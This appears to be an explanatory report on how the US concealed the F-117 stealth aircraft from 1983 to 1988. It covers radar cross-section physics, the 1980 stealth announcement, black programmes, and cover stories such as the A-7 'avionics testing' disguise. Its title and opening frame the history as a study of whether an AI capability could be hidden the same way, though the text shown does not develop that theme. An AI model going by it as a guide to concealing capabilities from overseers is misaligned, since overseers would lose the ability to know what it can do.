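# How the F-117 stealth aircraft was operated in secret from 1983 to 1988, and whether an AI capability could be hidden the same way

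## What was the F-117, and what exactly was secret about it?

The Lockheed F-117 was a single-seat, twin-engine attack aircraft that served in the United States Air Force from 1983 to 2008. It was the first combat aircraft designed around stealth, or low observability, which means using an aircraft's shape and radar-absorbing materials to make it hard to detect, above all by radar. It flew at night, below the speed of sound, to drop guided bombs on a small number of important targets. It was not built for air combat, despite the "F" for fighter in its name. Lockheed built 59 for service and five more for development.

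In August 1980 the American government announced that its engineers could build stealth aircraft. The first F-117 unit was ready for war in October 1983, but the government did not admit that the aircraft existed until November 1988. For those five years, outsiders knew that the technology worked but had no official word that anyone was flying it in service. This makes the F-117 a useful case for asking whether a company or a government could use an advanced AI system for years without admitting that it had one. The answer depends on what the Air Force hid and what it left in the open, which takes a little radar physics to explain.

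### How far away a radar can detect an aircraft

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up the echo. The outgoing waves spread as they travel and weaken with the square of the distance. The echo weakens by the same rule as it returns, so the power that reaches the receiver falls with the fourth power of the distance.

The echo also depends on the target's radar cross section, written σ and measured in square metres, which expresses how strongly the target reflects radar back to the receiver. It is the area of an imaginary object that would produce the same echo if it caught all the radar power falling on it and scattered that power evenly in every direction. Radar cross section can differ greatly from physical size. A flat metal plate facing the radar squarely has a cross section much larger than its own area, but when the plate is tilted, most of the reflection goes in another direction.

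For a radar with transmitted power $P_t$, antenna gains $G_t$ and $G_r$ (how tightly the antennas concentrate the beam) and wavelength $λ$, the power received from a target at distance $R$ is

$$P_r = \frac{P_t\, G_t\, G_r\, λ^2\, σ}{(4π)^3 R^4}$$

The radar detects the target as long as this power stays above the minimum its receiver can register. Setting $P_r$ equal to that minimum, solving for the distance and gathering everything except σ into a constant $K$ gives the maximum detection range:

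$$R_{max} = K\,σ^{1/4}$$

Because of the fourth root, small reductions in cross section barely shorten the radar's range. Cutting an aircraft's cross section by 90% still leaves the radar 56% of its range, because the fourth root of 0.1 is about 0.56. Cutting the range to 10% requires a cross section ten thousand times smaller. USAFA ECE's *The Radar Range Equation*, a course text from the US Air Force Academy, uses the example of a radar that can detect a target of one square metre at 472 km. The table applies the formula to that radar. The table's last column is calculated from the range, since the area a radar covers is proportional to the range squared.

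| Cut in cross section | Range left | Detection range of the example radar | Area covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 472 km | 100% |
| 10-fold | 56% | 265 km | 32% |
| 100-fold | 32% | 149 km | 10% |
| 1,000-fold | 18% | 84 km | 3% |
| 10,000-fold | 10% | 47 km | 1% |

Radar can still detect a stealth aircraft, but only at shorter range. When an aircraft approaches the example radar at 900 km/h, the radar crew has about 31 minutes of warning at the original range and under six minutes after a thousandfold cut in radar cross-section. Radars whose coverage used to overlap may also leave corridors between them. The defender can hardly restore the range with a stronger transmitter, since every doubling of range takes sixteen times the power.

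A commonly quoted cross section for the F-117 is about 0.001 square metres, the value in the 1,000-fold row. But no single number fully describes an aircraft, because its cross section changes with the viewing angle and the radar's wavelength. RF Cafe's *Radar Cross Section*, a handbook page for engineers, gives the example of a bomber whose cross section ranges from slightly more than one square metre at the angle where it reflects least to 100 square metres from the side. An air-defence commander would want to know the cross section at every angle and for each radar.

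### From Soviet missiles to a faceted aircraft

By the early 1970s, flying past Soviet-built radars and missiles had become very expensive for the Air Force. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history of projects at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that the agency itself commissioned, describes a 1972 raid on a bridge in North Vietnam in which 16 aircraft carried the bombs and 27 others went along to jam radars, drop radar-confusing chaff and attack the missile sites. In the Middle East war of 1973, Israel lost more than 100 combat aircraft in 18 days, a rate at which NATO's air forces would have lasted only weeks.

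In 1974 a Pentagon official, Chuck Myers, proposed a combat aircraft that would rely on its shape and coatings for protection instead of escorts. He called it Harvey, after the invisible rabbit in the play. Earlier spy planes had some stealth features, but only where these did not hurt flying performance much. DARPA paid several companies to study the idea. It left out Lockheed at first because it did not consider the company active in tactical aircraft and because Lockheed's earlier stealth work for the CIA was secret. Lockheed joined late by offering to work without payment.

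The theory that put Lockheed ahead came from Moscow. Engineers usually estimated a radar echo with a method called physical optics, which treats each patch of metal that the radar illuminates as part of an endless flat sheet and calculates the electric current that the radar wave sets up in it. That assumption fails near an edge. *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction* (Ufimtsev, 1962) added a second current that runs close to the edge, mostly within about a wavelength of it. Ufimtsev found the waves that this current radiates by comparing each edge of the object with the edge of an infinite wedge, a case that mathematicians had already solved. An engineer can then calculate the echo of a complicated body by adding the contributions of its faces, its edges and, where necessary, the waves that travel from one edge and strike another.

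A stealth aircraft's flat, steeply angled panels send the main reflection away from the radar, like tilted mirrors. Its edges, which may be a detail on an ordinary aircraft, therefore produce a large share of the reflection that still reaches the radar.

None of this was secret. A Moscow publisher printed the book, and the U.S. Air Force's Foreign Technology Division translated it in 1971 and approved the translation for unlimited public release. The Soviet air force neither classified the work nor used it, according to Richelson (2013), who edited a collection of declassified stealth documents for the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington.

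Denys Overholser, a Lockheed radar specialist, came across the translation in 1975. Until then, according to Van Atta and colleagues, both Lockheed and its main rival Northrop had predicted cross sections from rules of thumb and tests on models. Lockheed then wrote a computer program, ECHO I, in less than six weeks. It could predict the cross section of a complete aircraft, but only one made of the simple shapes that the equations covered, which is much of the reason the F-117 has flat, angled surfaces. The later B-2 bomber achieves a low cross section with continuous curves.

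Lockheed and Northrop tested models at a range in New Mexico. Lockheed's model had a lower radar cross section than the pole it stood on, so Lockheed had to build a new pole. According to the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *Project Harvey*, Lockheed won the competition in April 1976 partly because it could calculate the result in advance, which Northrop could not do.

The winner received a contract for two small test aircraft, code-named Have Blue. Each was 38 feet long, compared with 66 feet for the later F-117, and weighed about a quarter as much. They carried no weapons or mission equipment because they were built only to test whether an aircraft of this shape could fly and still return almost no radar echo. Holloman Air Force Base's *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters* recounts that a transport aircraft carried the first one, in pieces, from California to the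 Groom Lake test site in Nevada in the middle of the night, and that it first flew on 1 December 1977. Both aircraft crashed before the programme ended, the second with only two or three flights left, but the tests had already produced the necessary measurements.

The Air Force had been lukewarm because it saw limited use for a slow, unmanoeuvrable aircraft that could operate only at night. It had agreed to help pay for Have Blue only if the money did not come from its existing programmes, especially the F-16 fighter. After the test flights, William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, pushed for a real weapon at once and skipped the usual prototype stage. Lockheed received the full-scale development contract on 16 November 1978, according to DARPA, and the F-117 first flew 31 months later, on 18 June 1981. Perry's plan had called for an operational aircraft in four years.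 It took nearly five, which is still very quick.

### What a special access programme is

Ordinary classification grades documents by the damage their release would do and clears people to read up to a given level. A person with a Top Secret clearance can in principle see any Top Secret material the job requires. A special access programme further restricts who can see information about one subject. Under the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), officials may set one up when the threat to particular information is exceptional and the normal rules are not enough. To gain access, a person needs the right clearance, a demonstrated need to know, a further personnel check and a contribution to make to the programme or its oversight. The Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Security Manual* (2025) adds procedures for indoctrination briefings, polygraph tests,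 reports on foreign travel and debriefings. These are today's rules, but Have Blue already ran as a special access programme in 1976.

Secret programmes also differ in whether the government admits that they exist. The Federation of American Scientists, a group that has long followed government secrecy, distinguishes acknowledged programmes, whose existence officials may mention even though the contents stay classified, from unacknowledged ones, whose existence is itself secret. People in the business call the unacknowledged kind "black". The F-117 programme, code-named Senior Trend, was black. A spokesman for an acknowledged programme can answer a question with "that is classified", but a spokesman who said this about a black programme would be admitting that it exists.

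Some people outside a black programme know about it. The Pentagon has to report unacknowledged programmes to Congress, except that it may tell only eight senior members of the defence committees about a small "waived" class. The Armed Services Committees of both houses set up special subcommittees for stealth. Perry also chaired a review panel every two months, and he put research on how to defeat stealth into the same office that ran the stealth programmes. Van Atta and colleagues say this arrangement made up for some of the outside criticism lost to secrecy. Secrecy also helped the programme because few people could challenge its budget or add requirements.

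### Four kinds of secret

"The F-117 was secret" can mean at least four different things, and the government gave them up at different times.

One secret was whether such an aircraft could work at all, which this report calls the *feasibility secret*. In 1975 nobody had shown that a combat aircraft could lose nearly all of its radar cross section and still fly. Ufimtsev's book gave equations for the echo of a disk or a cylinder, but these did not show that a flyable aircraft with a tiny echo was possible. Have Blue did show this, but only a few people had access to the results. A rival who learns that such an aircraft is possible can spend money on copying or countering it without fearing that the idea is a fantasy. The secrecy about feasibility was never complete. Perry told Van Atta and colleagues that the existence of stealth research was already public when the weapon programme began,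 so he left the open research running and hid only the development of the weapon. The announcement of August 1980 revealed what was left of the feasibility secret.

The *possession secret* is the fact that a particular actor has a working example in service. From October 1983, the secret was that the Air Force had a unit of stealth aircraft it could send to war. A Soviet planner who knew only that stealth was feasible had reason to fund research on new radars, but one who knew that an F-117 unit existed would have had to allow for it in the next crisis, using the radars he already had.

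The *design secret* is how the aircraft is made. A clear photograph shows part of it, including the angles of the panels, the screens over the engine intakes and the flattened exhausts, but not the recipe for the absorbent coating or the software. Exposing the shape was serious because the equations were public, so a competent foreign laboratory with accurate dimensions could have made at least a rough estimate of the radar cross section.

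That estimate would have begun to reveal the *performance secret*, meaning how well the aircraft works. For the F-117, this includes its radar cross section from every angle and at every wavelength, the distance at which a given Soviet radar would detect it, and the weapons it carries. An adversary can know that an aircraft exists and what it looks like without knowing whether a particular missile battery could shoot it down.

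Some of these secrets can be revealed without revealing the others. Admitting to having a working stealth aircraft would also have confirmed that stealth was feasible. But the Pentagon could acknowledge that stealth was feasible without revealing that it had such an aircraft, and it did so from 1980 to 1988.

### When each secret was given up

Most of the dates below appear in *History and Lineage of the F-117A Stealth Fighter Organizations* (1991) by the 37th Fighter Wing, which took over the aircraft in 1989. The details of the 1990 display come from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990).

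| Date | Event | What the government gave up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 1977 | Have Blue flies for the first time | Nothing |
| 16 November 1978 | Lockheed receives the contract for the F-117 | Nothing |
| August 1980 | The Pentagon announces stealth technology | Feasibility |
| 18 June 1981 | The F-117 flies for the first time | Nothing |
| 26 October 1983 | The first unit reaches initial operational capability: enough aircraft and trained crews to go to war | Nothing |
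| 10 November 1988 | The Air Force acknowledges the F-117, and the Pentagon shows one blurred photograph | Possession, and a rough idea of the design |
| 21 April 1990 | Two F-117s land in front of a crowd at Nellis Air Force Base, Nevada | The outward design: shape and size. Officials still decline to name the weapons, and little emerges about how the aircraft performs its mission |

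## Why did the Pentagon announce stealth in 1980 and still hide the aircraft?

On 22 August 1980 Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's Secretary of Defense, confirmed at a press conference that the United States could build aircraft that existing air defences could not stop. He said that leaks had left him no choice. Republicans accused him of giving away a military secret to help Carter win re-election in November. Much of the evidence about his reasons comes from hearings that began five days later and led to a House Armed Services Committee report, *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981). The subcommittee that wrote it harshly criticised the Carter administration, although its chairman, Samuel Stratton, was a Democrat like Carter.

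### A secret that had already been in print

In July 1976 the trade publication Aerospace Daily reported that Lockheed was building a one-man, 12,000-pound stealth aircraft under a $90 million DARPA programme, according to *'Stealth' plane*, which The Christian Science Monitor published three days after Brown's press conference. The description fits Have Blue. The 1979 edition of Jane's All the World's Aircraft, the standard reference book, also described a single-seat Lockheed strike aircraft with a low radar signature, according to *Brown Says Plane Report Was Aimed to Hide Details* (Burt, 1980).

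Officials classified the programme's existence only in 1977, when they concluded that the technology would work on full-size manned aircraft and increased spending on it tenfold. By then the trade press had already published information about it, which remained public. In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of the Armed Forces Journal, wrote a fairly detailed article on stealth entirely from unclassified sources. The Pentagon asked him not to publish it, and he agreed. The subcommittee gave him much of the credit for the press silence of the next two years, so the secret had depended partly on his cooperation.

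By 1980 the programme had outgrown this arrangement. Its annual budget was perhaps a hundred times what it had been at the start, and thousands of people worked on it. In late spring Perry, who ran Pentagon research, increased the number of members and officials of Congress who knew about stealth from very few to more than a hundred, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Invisible Airplane Issue* (1980). He needed Congress to pay for the work. He was also in a dispute over bombers. Carter had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and Congress now wanted a new bomber by 1987. Some of the people Perry briefed suspected that he was exaggerating stealth to stop them from ordering a conventional bomber.

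### From the first leak to the press conference

On 28 June the Washington Post reported that the United States was developing a secret bomber that enemy radar could not detect. Perry discussed the article with Admiral Daniel Murphy, the Pentagon official in charge of security policy, and they decided to ignore it in the hope that nobody would follow it up. Perry then warned Brown that they could not hide the programme's existence much longer and that a controlled announcement would be better than a string of leaks, but he recommended keeping its existence classified for now. Brown told him to draft new security rules in case they needed them.

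The hope lasted about six weeks. On 11 August the magazine Aviation Week mentioned that several people in the Senate thought Perry had oversold "stealth" aircraft to block the new bomber. On 14 August the Washington Post ran a front-page article that used the word "Stealth" and explained that the aircraft would give radar almost nothing to detect. Perry told the subcommittee that this article had "irretrievably compromised" the programme's existence. He sent Brown the new rules the same day, and the two arranged to meet on 16 August to make a final decision.

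The disclosure that followed is hard to defend as security practice. On 18 August Perry telephoned Schemmer, offered him a briefing as thanks for holding back his 1978 article, and urged him to publish the story by 21 August. Schemmer took the briefing but told Perry that releasing the information was irresponsible. On 20 August Perry briefed the House Armed Services Committee and asked for absolute secrecy. That evening ABC News ran several minutes on stealth, with charts and drawings, and one member complained that viewers had received clearer information than the committee. Brown held his press conference on 22 August.

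### Brown's three options

Brown told the subcommittee that he had considered three responses to the leaks.

The first option was to say nothing. He rejected it because a "no comment" about a spectacular story by a respected reporter amounts to confirming it. Silence would also have set no new limit on what officials could discuss. Reporters would have competed for the next detail, and he expected some of those details to do much more damage.

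Brown could also have tried to discredit the story, but he thought this was wrong and cited Watergate as a lesson in what happens when a government deceives its own public. He also thought it would fail, since the Soviet embassy read both publications closely and took them seriously. Brown did not mention it here, but a denial would also have held only as long as none of the more than one hundred people in Congress who knew contradicted it.

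So he decided to confirm what had leaked and keep the rest secret. He called this a "firebreak", after the strip of ground that firefighters clear to stop a fire from spreading.

Perry's new guidelines set out where the line ran. They declassified the existence of the programme and kept its technical and operational details secret. At the press conference, which Air Force Magazine's *Pentagon News Conference* (1980) gives in full, he listed the protected information:

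- the specific techniques that make an aircraft harder to detect
- how well each technique works
- the characteristics of particular aircraft
- the money going to particular programmes
- schedules and dates of entry into service

The last three items covered the F-117 without naming it. An official who followed the list could discuss stealth in general but had to refuse any question about a particular aircraft. A refusal revealed little, because officials had to refuse whether or not the aircraft existed.

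### What the announcement left out

When Brown spoke, Lockheed had been under contract to develop the F-117 for 21 months and the aircraft was ten months from flying, but none of the speakers mentioned it. Brown said the technology had worked in tests and the Pentagon was applying it to "a number of military aircraft". Perry added that several different vehicles had flown. Most questions were about a bomber, which Brown said was still at the design stage. When a reporter asked about fighters, Brown said the technology could apply to them too, as it could "across the board".

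Brown and Perry answered other questions just as carefully. When a reporter asked whether Lockheed was involved, Brown declined to name any contractor because that would help people focus on one or a few aircraft. Another reporter cited a published claim that three test aircraft had crashed because of their unusual shape, and Perry called the report incorrect. Both Have Blue aircraft had crashed, so his denial may have been accurate about the number or the cause, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean there had been no crashes. When asked directly whether any had crashed, Brown refused to discuss the test programme.

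Schemmer's article *US Has Been Flying Virtually Invisible Aircraft for Over Two Years*, which came out just before the press conference, is strong evidence that the Pentagon did not use the bomber as a decoy for the fighter. Under a subheading about tactical versions, meaning fighters and battlefield attack aircraft, Schemmer reported that several were in production. He wrote that none was yet operational, but that the Pentagon aimed to bring them into service unusually early. He also noted that neither the Post nor Aviation Week had mentioned tactical aircraft. According to an office note filed with the CIA's copy, he pointed this out "with some glee".

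Schemmer had known about the programme since 1978, so the Pentagon may not have been his source for every detail. But he quoted a senior defence official on the differences between the air-to-air and air-to-ground versions, which an official who wanted reporters to think only of bombers would probably not have discussed with him. The Christian Science Monitor's *US tests a new 'phantom' jet* repeated the claim about tactical aircraft on the day of Brown's press conference. The official announcement left out the fighter, but the public could read about it in the press.

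### The case for keeping quiet

General Richard Ellis led the Strategic Air Command, which would have flown any stealth bomber. When he read the Post on 14 August, he cabled General Lew Allen, the Air Force chief of staff, that the story had "brought the hair up on the back of my neck". He argued that years of warning would let the Soviet Union prepare a defence before the aircraft entered service, which would kill the system. He asked Allen to have the story discredited at once. Ellis testified that Allen shared his view.

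The subcommittee praised Ellis for speaking up but did not adopt his remedy. Its members thought Brown should have said "no comment", and doubted that this could have drawn more attention or done more damage than a press conference. According to Burt, Stratton told Brown at the hearing that "protecting information by giving a little bit out is a strange strategy".

They argued mainly that a government deciding where to spend its defence budget can do much more with official confirmation than with rumours, and that Brown had therefore given the Soviet Union more than all the leaks together. With a stealth bomber at least a decade away, the Soviets would have time to copy the technology and develop countermeasures.

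The press coverage supports the critics more than Brown allowed. According to Schemmer's summary of the Post's article of 14 August, a Pentagon science panel had reportedly discouraged the idea that anyone could build a virtually invisible aircraft soon. A Soviet analyst reading it would have had reason to doubt that stealth was feasible. Brown removed that doubt by announcing that tests had proved the technology and that it would also beat the air defences the Soviets were then developing. The leaks had revealed a programme, but Brown gave away most of the secret that it could work. At the press conference, one reporter asked how stealth could be so secret when newspapers had written about an invisible bomber in March 1979. Brown replied, to laughter, "Then why are you all here?" His answer conceded the critics' point that his word counted for more than the newspapers'.

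Brown's forecast about silence is harder to judge. Silence after the June article had gained six weeks, which supports the subcommittee's view, but it had not prevented the August leaks, as Brown could point out. Schemmer's original article was also still unpublished. Perry said his greatest worry was the detail the Armed Forces Journal had gathered in 1978, and Schemmer had less reason to withhold that detail once competitors were printing the story.

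The subcommittee's criticisms of how the Pentagon handled secrets were better supported. Murphy, nominally responsible for protecting secrets, had no list of what was classified. Nobody asked for an investigation of the leaks until 26 August, the day before the hearings began. Brown answered that stopping future disclosures mattered more than finding the source of old ones. The subcommittee never received a document showing when or why he had declassified the programme. It recommended that no single official, not even the Secretary of Defense, be able to declassify the most important military secrets without review by a panel that included the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It also wanted a law, modelled partly on Britain's Official Secrets Act, that would penalise publishing such secrets or at least make publishers name their sources.

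### Was it election politics?

The timing looked bad because the August leaks began during the Democratic convention, when Carter was running against Ronald Reagan, who called him weak on defence. The Post's article of 14 August was partly a campaign story. It reported that Carter would commit himself to a new bomber to get ahead of the Republicans, and quoted a Carter campaign official promising that voters would hear about "bomber breakthroughs".

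Reagan said on 4 September that the disclosures had given Moscow a ten-year head start, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Tale of Two Bombers* (2006). Schemmer, who had received the exclusive briefing, told the subcommittee that it was "a directed leak for political purposes", the Washington Post reported in *Recipient of Leak on 'Stealth' Calls It a Political Move* (1980). The Des Moines Register saw his special treatment as evidence of a political motive. In *'Leaking' for Political Gain* (1980), it asked why, if earlier stories had forced Brown to act, the Pentagon had promised Schemmer that no other reporter would get a briefing until his article was out.

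Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, a former head of the Navy who supported Reagan, made the strongest accusation. He testified that sources in the Pentagon and the White House had told him Carter ordered the first leaks to give Brown an excuse to announce the rest. He named David Aaron, the deputy national security adviser, as the source for the Post's article.

The administration denied all of this. Carter wrote to the subcommittee that neither he nor any aide acting on his authority had leaked anything, though he had approved Brown's decision to go public. Aaron swore in an affidavit that he was not the Post's source. The White House's *Charges Against the President and Administration Officials by Admiral Elmo R. Zumwalt* (1980) added that George Wilson, the Post's defence reporter, had called the accusation false. Aaron never testified. Carter's lawyer told the subcommittee that the President had directed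 Aaron not to appear at a public hearing, and the White House and the subcommittee were still arguing about executive privilege when Congress left for the election.

In *Perth Amboy, New Jersey Informal Exchange With Reporters* (1980), Carter also pointed out that stealth's existence had been unclassified under the previous Republican administration, and that his own had classified it and kept it secret for three years. Brown had revealed only that the programme existed. The first August story, in Aviation Week, had also criticised the administration, which makes it less likely that the administration planted it. Burt (1980) reported in *U.S. Security and Politics* that, according to defence officials, they had to tell Congress about stealth to get more money for it, and this made disclosure inevitable.

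The subcommittee concluded that Brown had held the press conference to make the administration look good, but that it lacked the evidence to say whether the administration had also arranged the leaks. More than two months into its inquiry, the FBI still could not tell whether the leak had been authorised. A quarter of a century later, Air & Space Forces Magazine judged the charge against the Pentagon "almost certainly" wrong, but thought the first leaks had probably come from the White House.

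Both motives were probably at work. Perry said he prepared new rules after the June article, which would explain why a plan was ready in August, although his own testimony is the main evidence for this. The briefing for Schemmer may have been a reward for an editor who had kept quiet for two years, as Perry told him. But damage control does not explain the tone of the announcement. A short statement could have set the new rules. Brown called stealth "a formidable instrument of peace" and said that it altered the military balance, three months before an election in which Carter was accused of neglecting defence.

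### Did the new line hold?

The table compares Perry's list of what he meant to protect with what the press had already published by early September 1980.

| Protected information | What was in print |
|---|---|
| Specific techniques | Schemmer described the general methods: shaping, absorbing materials and shielded exhausts |
| How well each technique works | Officials' claims that existing defences were almost useless, without measurements |
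| Characteristics of particular aircraft | Jane's had a single-seat Lockheed strike aircraft; Aerospace Daily had a weight of 12,000 pounds |
| Money for particular programmes | A total of hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and the 1976 figure of $90 million for the DARPA project |
| Schedules | Schemmer had several tactical versions in production, and 300 to 400 stealth aircraft in service by about 1990 |

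Secret details leaked from the first day. The most serious leak concerned schedules, because Schemmer had reported that tactical aircraft were in production. But the press published true and false details together. Lockheed built only 59 F-117s for service, far fewer than the reported 300. *Newsweek*, in its issue of 1 September, said designers were eliminating flat surfaces and sharp corners, but the F-117 was made up almost entirely of them. Readers could not tell which reports to believe, and officials would not help them.

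The subcommittee's own argument therefore supports part of Brown's policy. If official confirmation helps an adversary much more than rumour does, it mattered that the Pentagon did not confirm the fighter even after the press had described it. The ten-year head start that worried Ellis and Reagan applied to a bomber. The F-117 was ready for war only three years after the announcement, which left far less time to design, build and deploy new radars.

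Brown did not expect this silence to last. Asked when the public might see a stealth aircraft, he said it was hard to believe the military could have one operational "for very long and not let some things get out".

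## How did the Air Force fly the F-117 for years without showing it?

During the five years that the F-117 served unacknowledged, its unit grew to some 2,500 people with their own airfield. The Air Force could not hide that many people, so it concentrated on hiding the aircraft and gave outsiders an ordinary explanation for anything else they might notice. Very few people outside the programme had seen an F-117. Holloman Air Force Base's *Nighthawk pilots reflect on F-117's legacy* overstates the secrecy when it says that only those directly involved knew the aircraft existed, since the press had reported on stealth fighters in 1980.

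### A base on an old bombing range

The unit flew from the Tonopah Test Range airfield in Nevada, about 130 miles north-west of Las Vegas. Groom Lake, the secret test site, was too small for a combat unit, and basing one there would have let many more people see the other projects. Tonopah lay on government land that the military had used for bombing practice since 1940. Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, had tested equipment there since 1956 but had built very little. According to the 37th Fighter Wing, the only construction in Sandia's 1975 plans for the area was one maintenance building and improvements to a 6,000-foot runway.

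The Air Force began to enlarge the airfield at Tonopah in October 1979, at first for another secret unit, the 4477th Test and Evaluation Squadron. This squadron flew Soviet MiG fighters, which the United States had obtained covertly, to teach American pilots how to fight them. The first two phases of construction, for the MiG squadron, cost $24 million and added a longer runway, hangars and a dining hall. In March 1981 about 600 workers arrived to build for the F-117, which cost another $79 million. They worked so fast that they had finished half the construction when the design was only 65% complete. The MiG squadron's construction was still going on, so all the work looked like one continuous project. Tonopah was already a busy, closed airfield when the first F-117 arrived.

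The Air Force spent another $100 million in the 1984 and 1985 budget years, doubling the dormitory space and adding 40 permanent buildings. Construction for the whole F-117 programme cost $295.4 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, less than 5% of the programme's total cost of $6.56 billion.

The remote site hid the aircraft from the public, though not perfectly, because public land overlooks the airfield. The Air Force also kept the F-117s in hangars by day, which hid their shape from Soviet satellites and from anyone on the base without clearance. Tonopah eventually had 54 of these hangars, nearly one for each aircraft. Jalopnik's *Keeping Stealth Stealthy* describes them as parallel rows with a taxiway between them known as "the canyon".

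### Flying in the dark

Until November 1988, pilots flew the F-117 from Tonopah only at night. This suited their training, since the aircraft would have attacked at night in a war, but the Air Force was stricter than tactics required. In the early years, work often did not begin until an hour after sunset. Ground crews launched the aircraft with the lights out. Brad Smith, an avionics technician who arrived in May 1988, told Jalopnik that crews had only a government-issue flashlight to launch a black aircraft, and walked with a hand at their forehead to avoid bumping into it. Lockheed's new aircraft also arrived at night, inside C-5 transports, so nobody could watch one fly in from California.

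Darkness hid the F-117 from people on the ground, but air traffic controllers still had to know that something was in the air. Scott, who interviewed Howell Estes, the unit's commander from 1984, writes in *The First Nighthawks* that F-117 pilots therefore used the call signs and identifiers of the A-7, an older attack aircraft the unit also flew. At first they also had to stay inside the Nellis range, the huge military training area around Tonopah, where the Air Force controlled the airspace and could keep other aircraft away.

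A unit preparing for war has to practise on unfamiliar targets, so under Estes the pilots began to fly practice attacks outside the range. One of them flew an F-117 over the centre of Las Vegas, where the lights of the Strip lit up its underside. An air traffic controller told the crew of an F-16 flying below it that there was an A-7 1,000 feet above them. The F-16 pilot replied that he did not know what it was, but it was certainly no A-7. The F-117 pilot reported this to Tonopah, and security officials met the F-16 crew after they landed and ordered them to keep quiet. The controller had believed the false call sign because he had only his radio and radar to go on, while the F-16 pilot could see the aircraft.

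The Air Force accepted the extra exposure. In May 1985, inspectors from Tactical Air Command, which ran the Air Force's fighter units, sent eight F-117s against targets in Utah, Idaho and California that the pilots had never seen. The unit hit all of them. Verne Orr, the Secretary of the Air Force, congratulated Estes and added, "But you can't tell anybody!" Some sightings did no harm because people drew the wrong conclusion from them. According to *Remembering the F-117 Nighthawk* (Barnett, 2018), the aircraft became a UFO in Nevada folklore.

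### The A-7 cover story

Officially, the F-117's first unit, the 4450th Tactical Group, tested electronic equipment on the A-7. Its headquarters were at Nellis, a large, well-known base on the edge of Las Vegas, but it did its secret work at Tonopah, according to the Nevada Aerospace Hall of Fame.

The Air Force chose the A-7 partly because its cockpit layout and avionics resembled those planned for the F-117, so pilots could train on it before Lockheed had delivered any F-117s. The A-7 also gave the unit an aircraft it could show openly. From the summer of 1981, A-7s were a common sight on the flight line at Nellis, near two off-limits house trailers that served as the group's offices. At Tonopah, they stood outside in daylight while the F-117s stayed in their hangars.

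In the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *A Look Back…to the People Making the F-117 the World's Greatest*, Sandy Sharpe, an early squadron commander, described how the staff kept up their cover story. They told people that they did "avionics testing", and they always carried a pod of electronic equipment for confusing enemy radar. Because they often flew at night, outsiders assumed they were testing the electronics in the dark. They also designed a unit badge, since normal units had one. It showed a nighthawk holding lightning bolts, which fit the electronics story, but the stiletto in its beak stood for stealth and its ruby eye for the F-117's laser.

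The Air Force chose dull official names. It called the flying squadrons "test squadrons" and gave most parts of the group a letter, such as A-Unit or P-Unit. The organisation that built the base was set up to support "new activities programmed on the Northern Range Complex".

This was a good cover story because it explained most of what outsiders could see: the pilots, the aircraft, the night flights and the secrecy, since the military often classifies electronic equipment. Much of it was also true, so anyone who checked would have found pilots flying A-7s. The 37th Fighter Wing's history describes the avionics tests as a guise only until October 1982, when the unit's own pilots began to fly the F-117. But the A-7s stayed until January 1989, and the incident over Las Vegas shows that under Estes, pilots still used them as a disguise.

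The weak point of the A-7 cover story was the plane's age. The Air Force was retiring A-7s from its regular units, so a new unit that flew them looked odd to anyone who knew the fleet well.

Some accounts suggest that the Air Force also gave curious people a false or lesser secret to find. In one often repeated story, which may be exaggerated, the unit took A-7s to South Korea in 1984 with old napalm canisters painted black and labelled as a nuclear-powered anti-radar device, and guards forced the ground staff to look away.

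A second example is from 1984, when a general, Robert Bond, died flying one of the MiGs in Nevada. The Air Force could not pass off a general's death as a routine accident. Isegoria's *It would be another four years before the public had any idea*, a blog post that quotes Annie Jacobsen's book on Area 51, recounts that the Pentagon disclosed the MiG programme so that reporters would not dig further and find other secret programmes, including the F-117. If so, this was Brown's firebreak again, though one popular book is thin evidence for the motive.

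### How one pilot learned the secret

Alton Whitley, the first pilot from the unit to fly the F-117, joined it without knowing what it was. In the autumn of 1980 he was a major teaching at the Fighter Weapons School at Nellis, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993). Someone asked him to report to Room 10 of a building for visiting officers at a certain hour. A man opened the door a few inches, asked for his identity card, shut the door and let him in a few minutes later.

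The man was Colonel Robert Jackson, the 4450th's first commander. He asked whether Whitley would postpone a staff college course and stay at Nellis to fly A-7s, which he had flown in Vietnam. Jackson would not answer questions, and Whitley had to decide before leaving the room, without talking to his wife. He accepted, which meant that he would keep flying, the family would keep their house in Las Vegas and his wife would keep her job. A pilot who refused would have learned only that someone was recruiting A-7 pilots.

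For the next few months the Air Force used the cover story on Whitley too. He and the other early recruits set up A-7 training in an isolated corner of Nellis, believing that they were preparing for avionics tests. Such tests did not explain why the Air Force was spending heavily on security and classified communications for one small building, or why most of the new pilots were combat veterans. Jackson did not tolerate speculation about this, even inside the group.

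Senior officers told the pilots the truth one at a time, when they judged each man ready. Waiting gave Jackson months to watch a recruit before trusting him with anything important. Whitley found out when Jerry Fleming, the director of operations, showed him drawings of the F-117 and a photograph of a ground-test model. On the rest of the base, only the two-star general in charge of the Fighter Weapons Center knew the unit's real mission.

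By 1988 the Air Force briefed new ground staff much faster. Smith's group sat in a secure room at Nellis, signed a stack of papers and watched a film of the aircraft. Smith recalled that one of the papers listed death as a possible penalty for revealing government secrets. The official briefing them had them repeat the word "stealth" three times and then told them never to say it again. They avoided the word at Tonopah, even among themselves.

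Whitley's next job was to plan flight training for an aircraft he had never seen. When he visited Lockheed's plant in Burbank, California, engineers kept using phrases such as "ought to" and "probably" to describe how it would fly. Then the first production aircraft crashed on take-off with a Lockheed pilot flying it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), the controls for pitch (nose up or down) and yaw (nose left or right) had been mixed up, so the aircraft swung sideways when the pilot tried to change its pitch. He survived with a broken leg.

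The magazine's article on Whitley dates this crash to June 1982, while other histories give 20 April. The earlier date fits better because, according to the same article, Lockheed delivered its first operational aircraft in June, and the Air Force never received the one that crashed.

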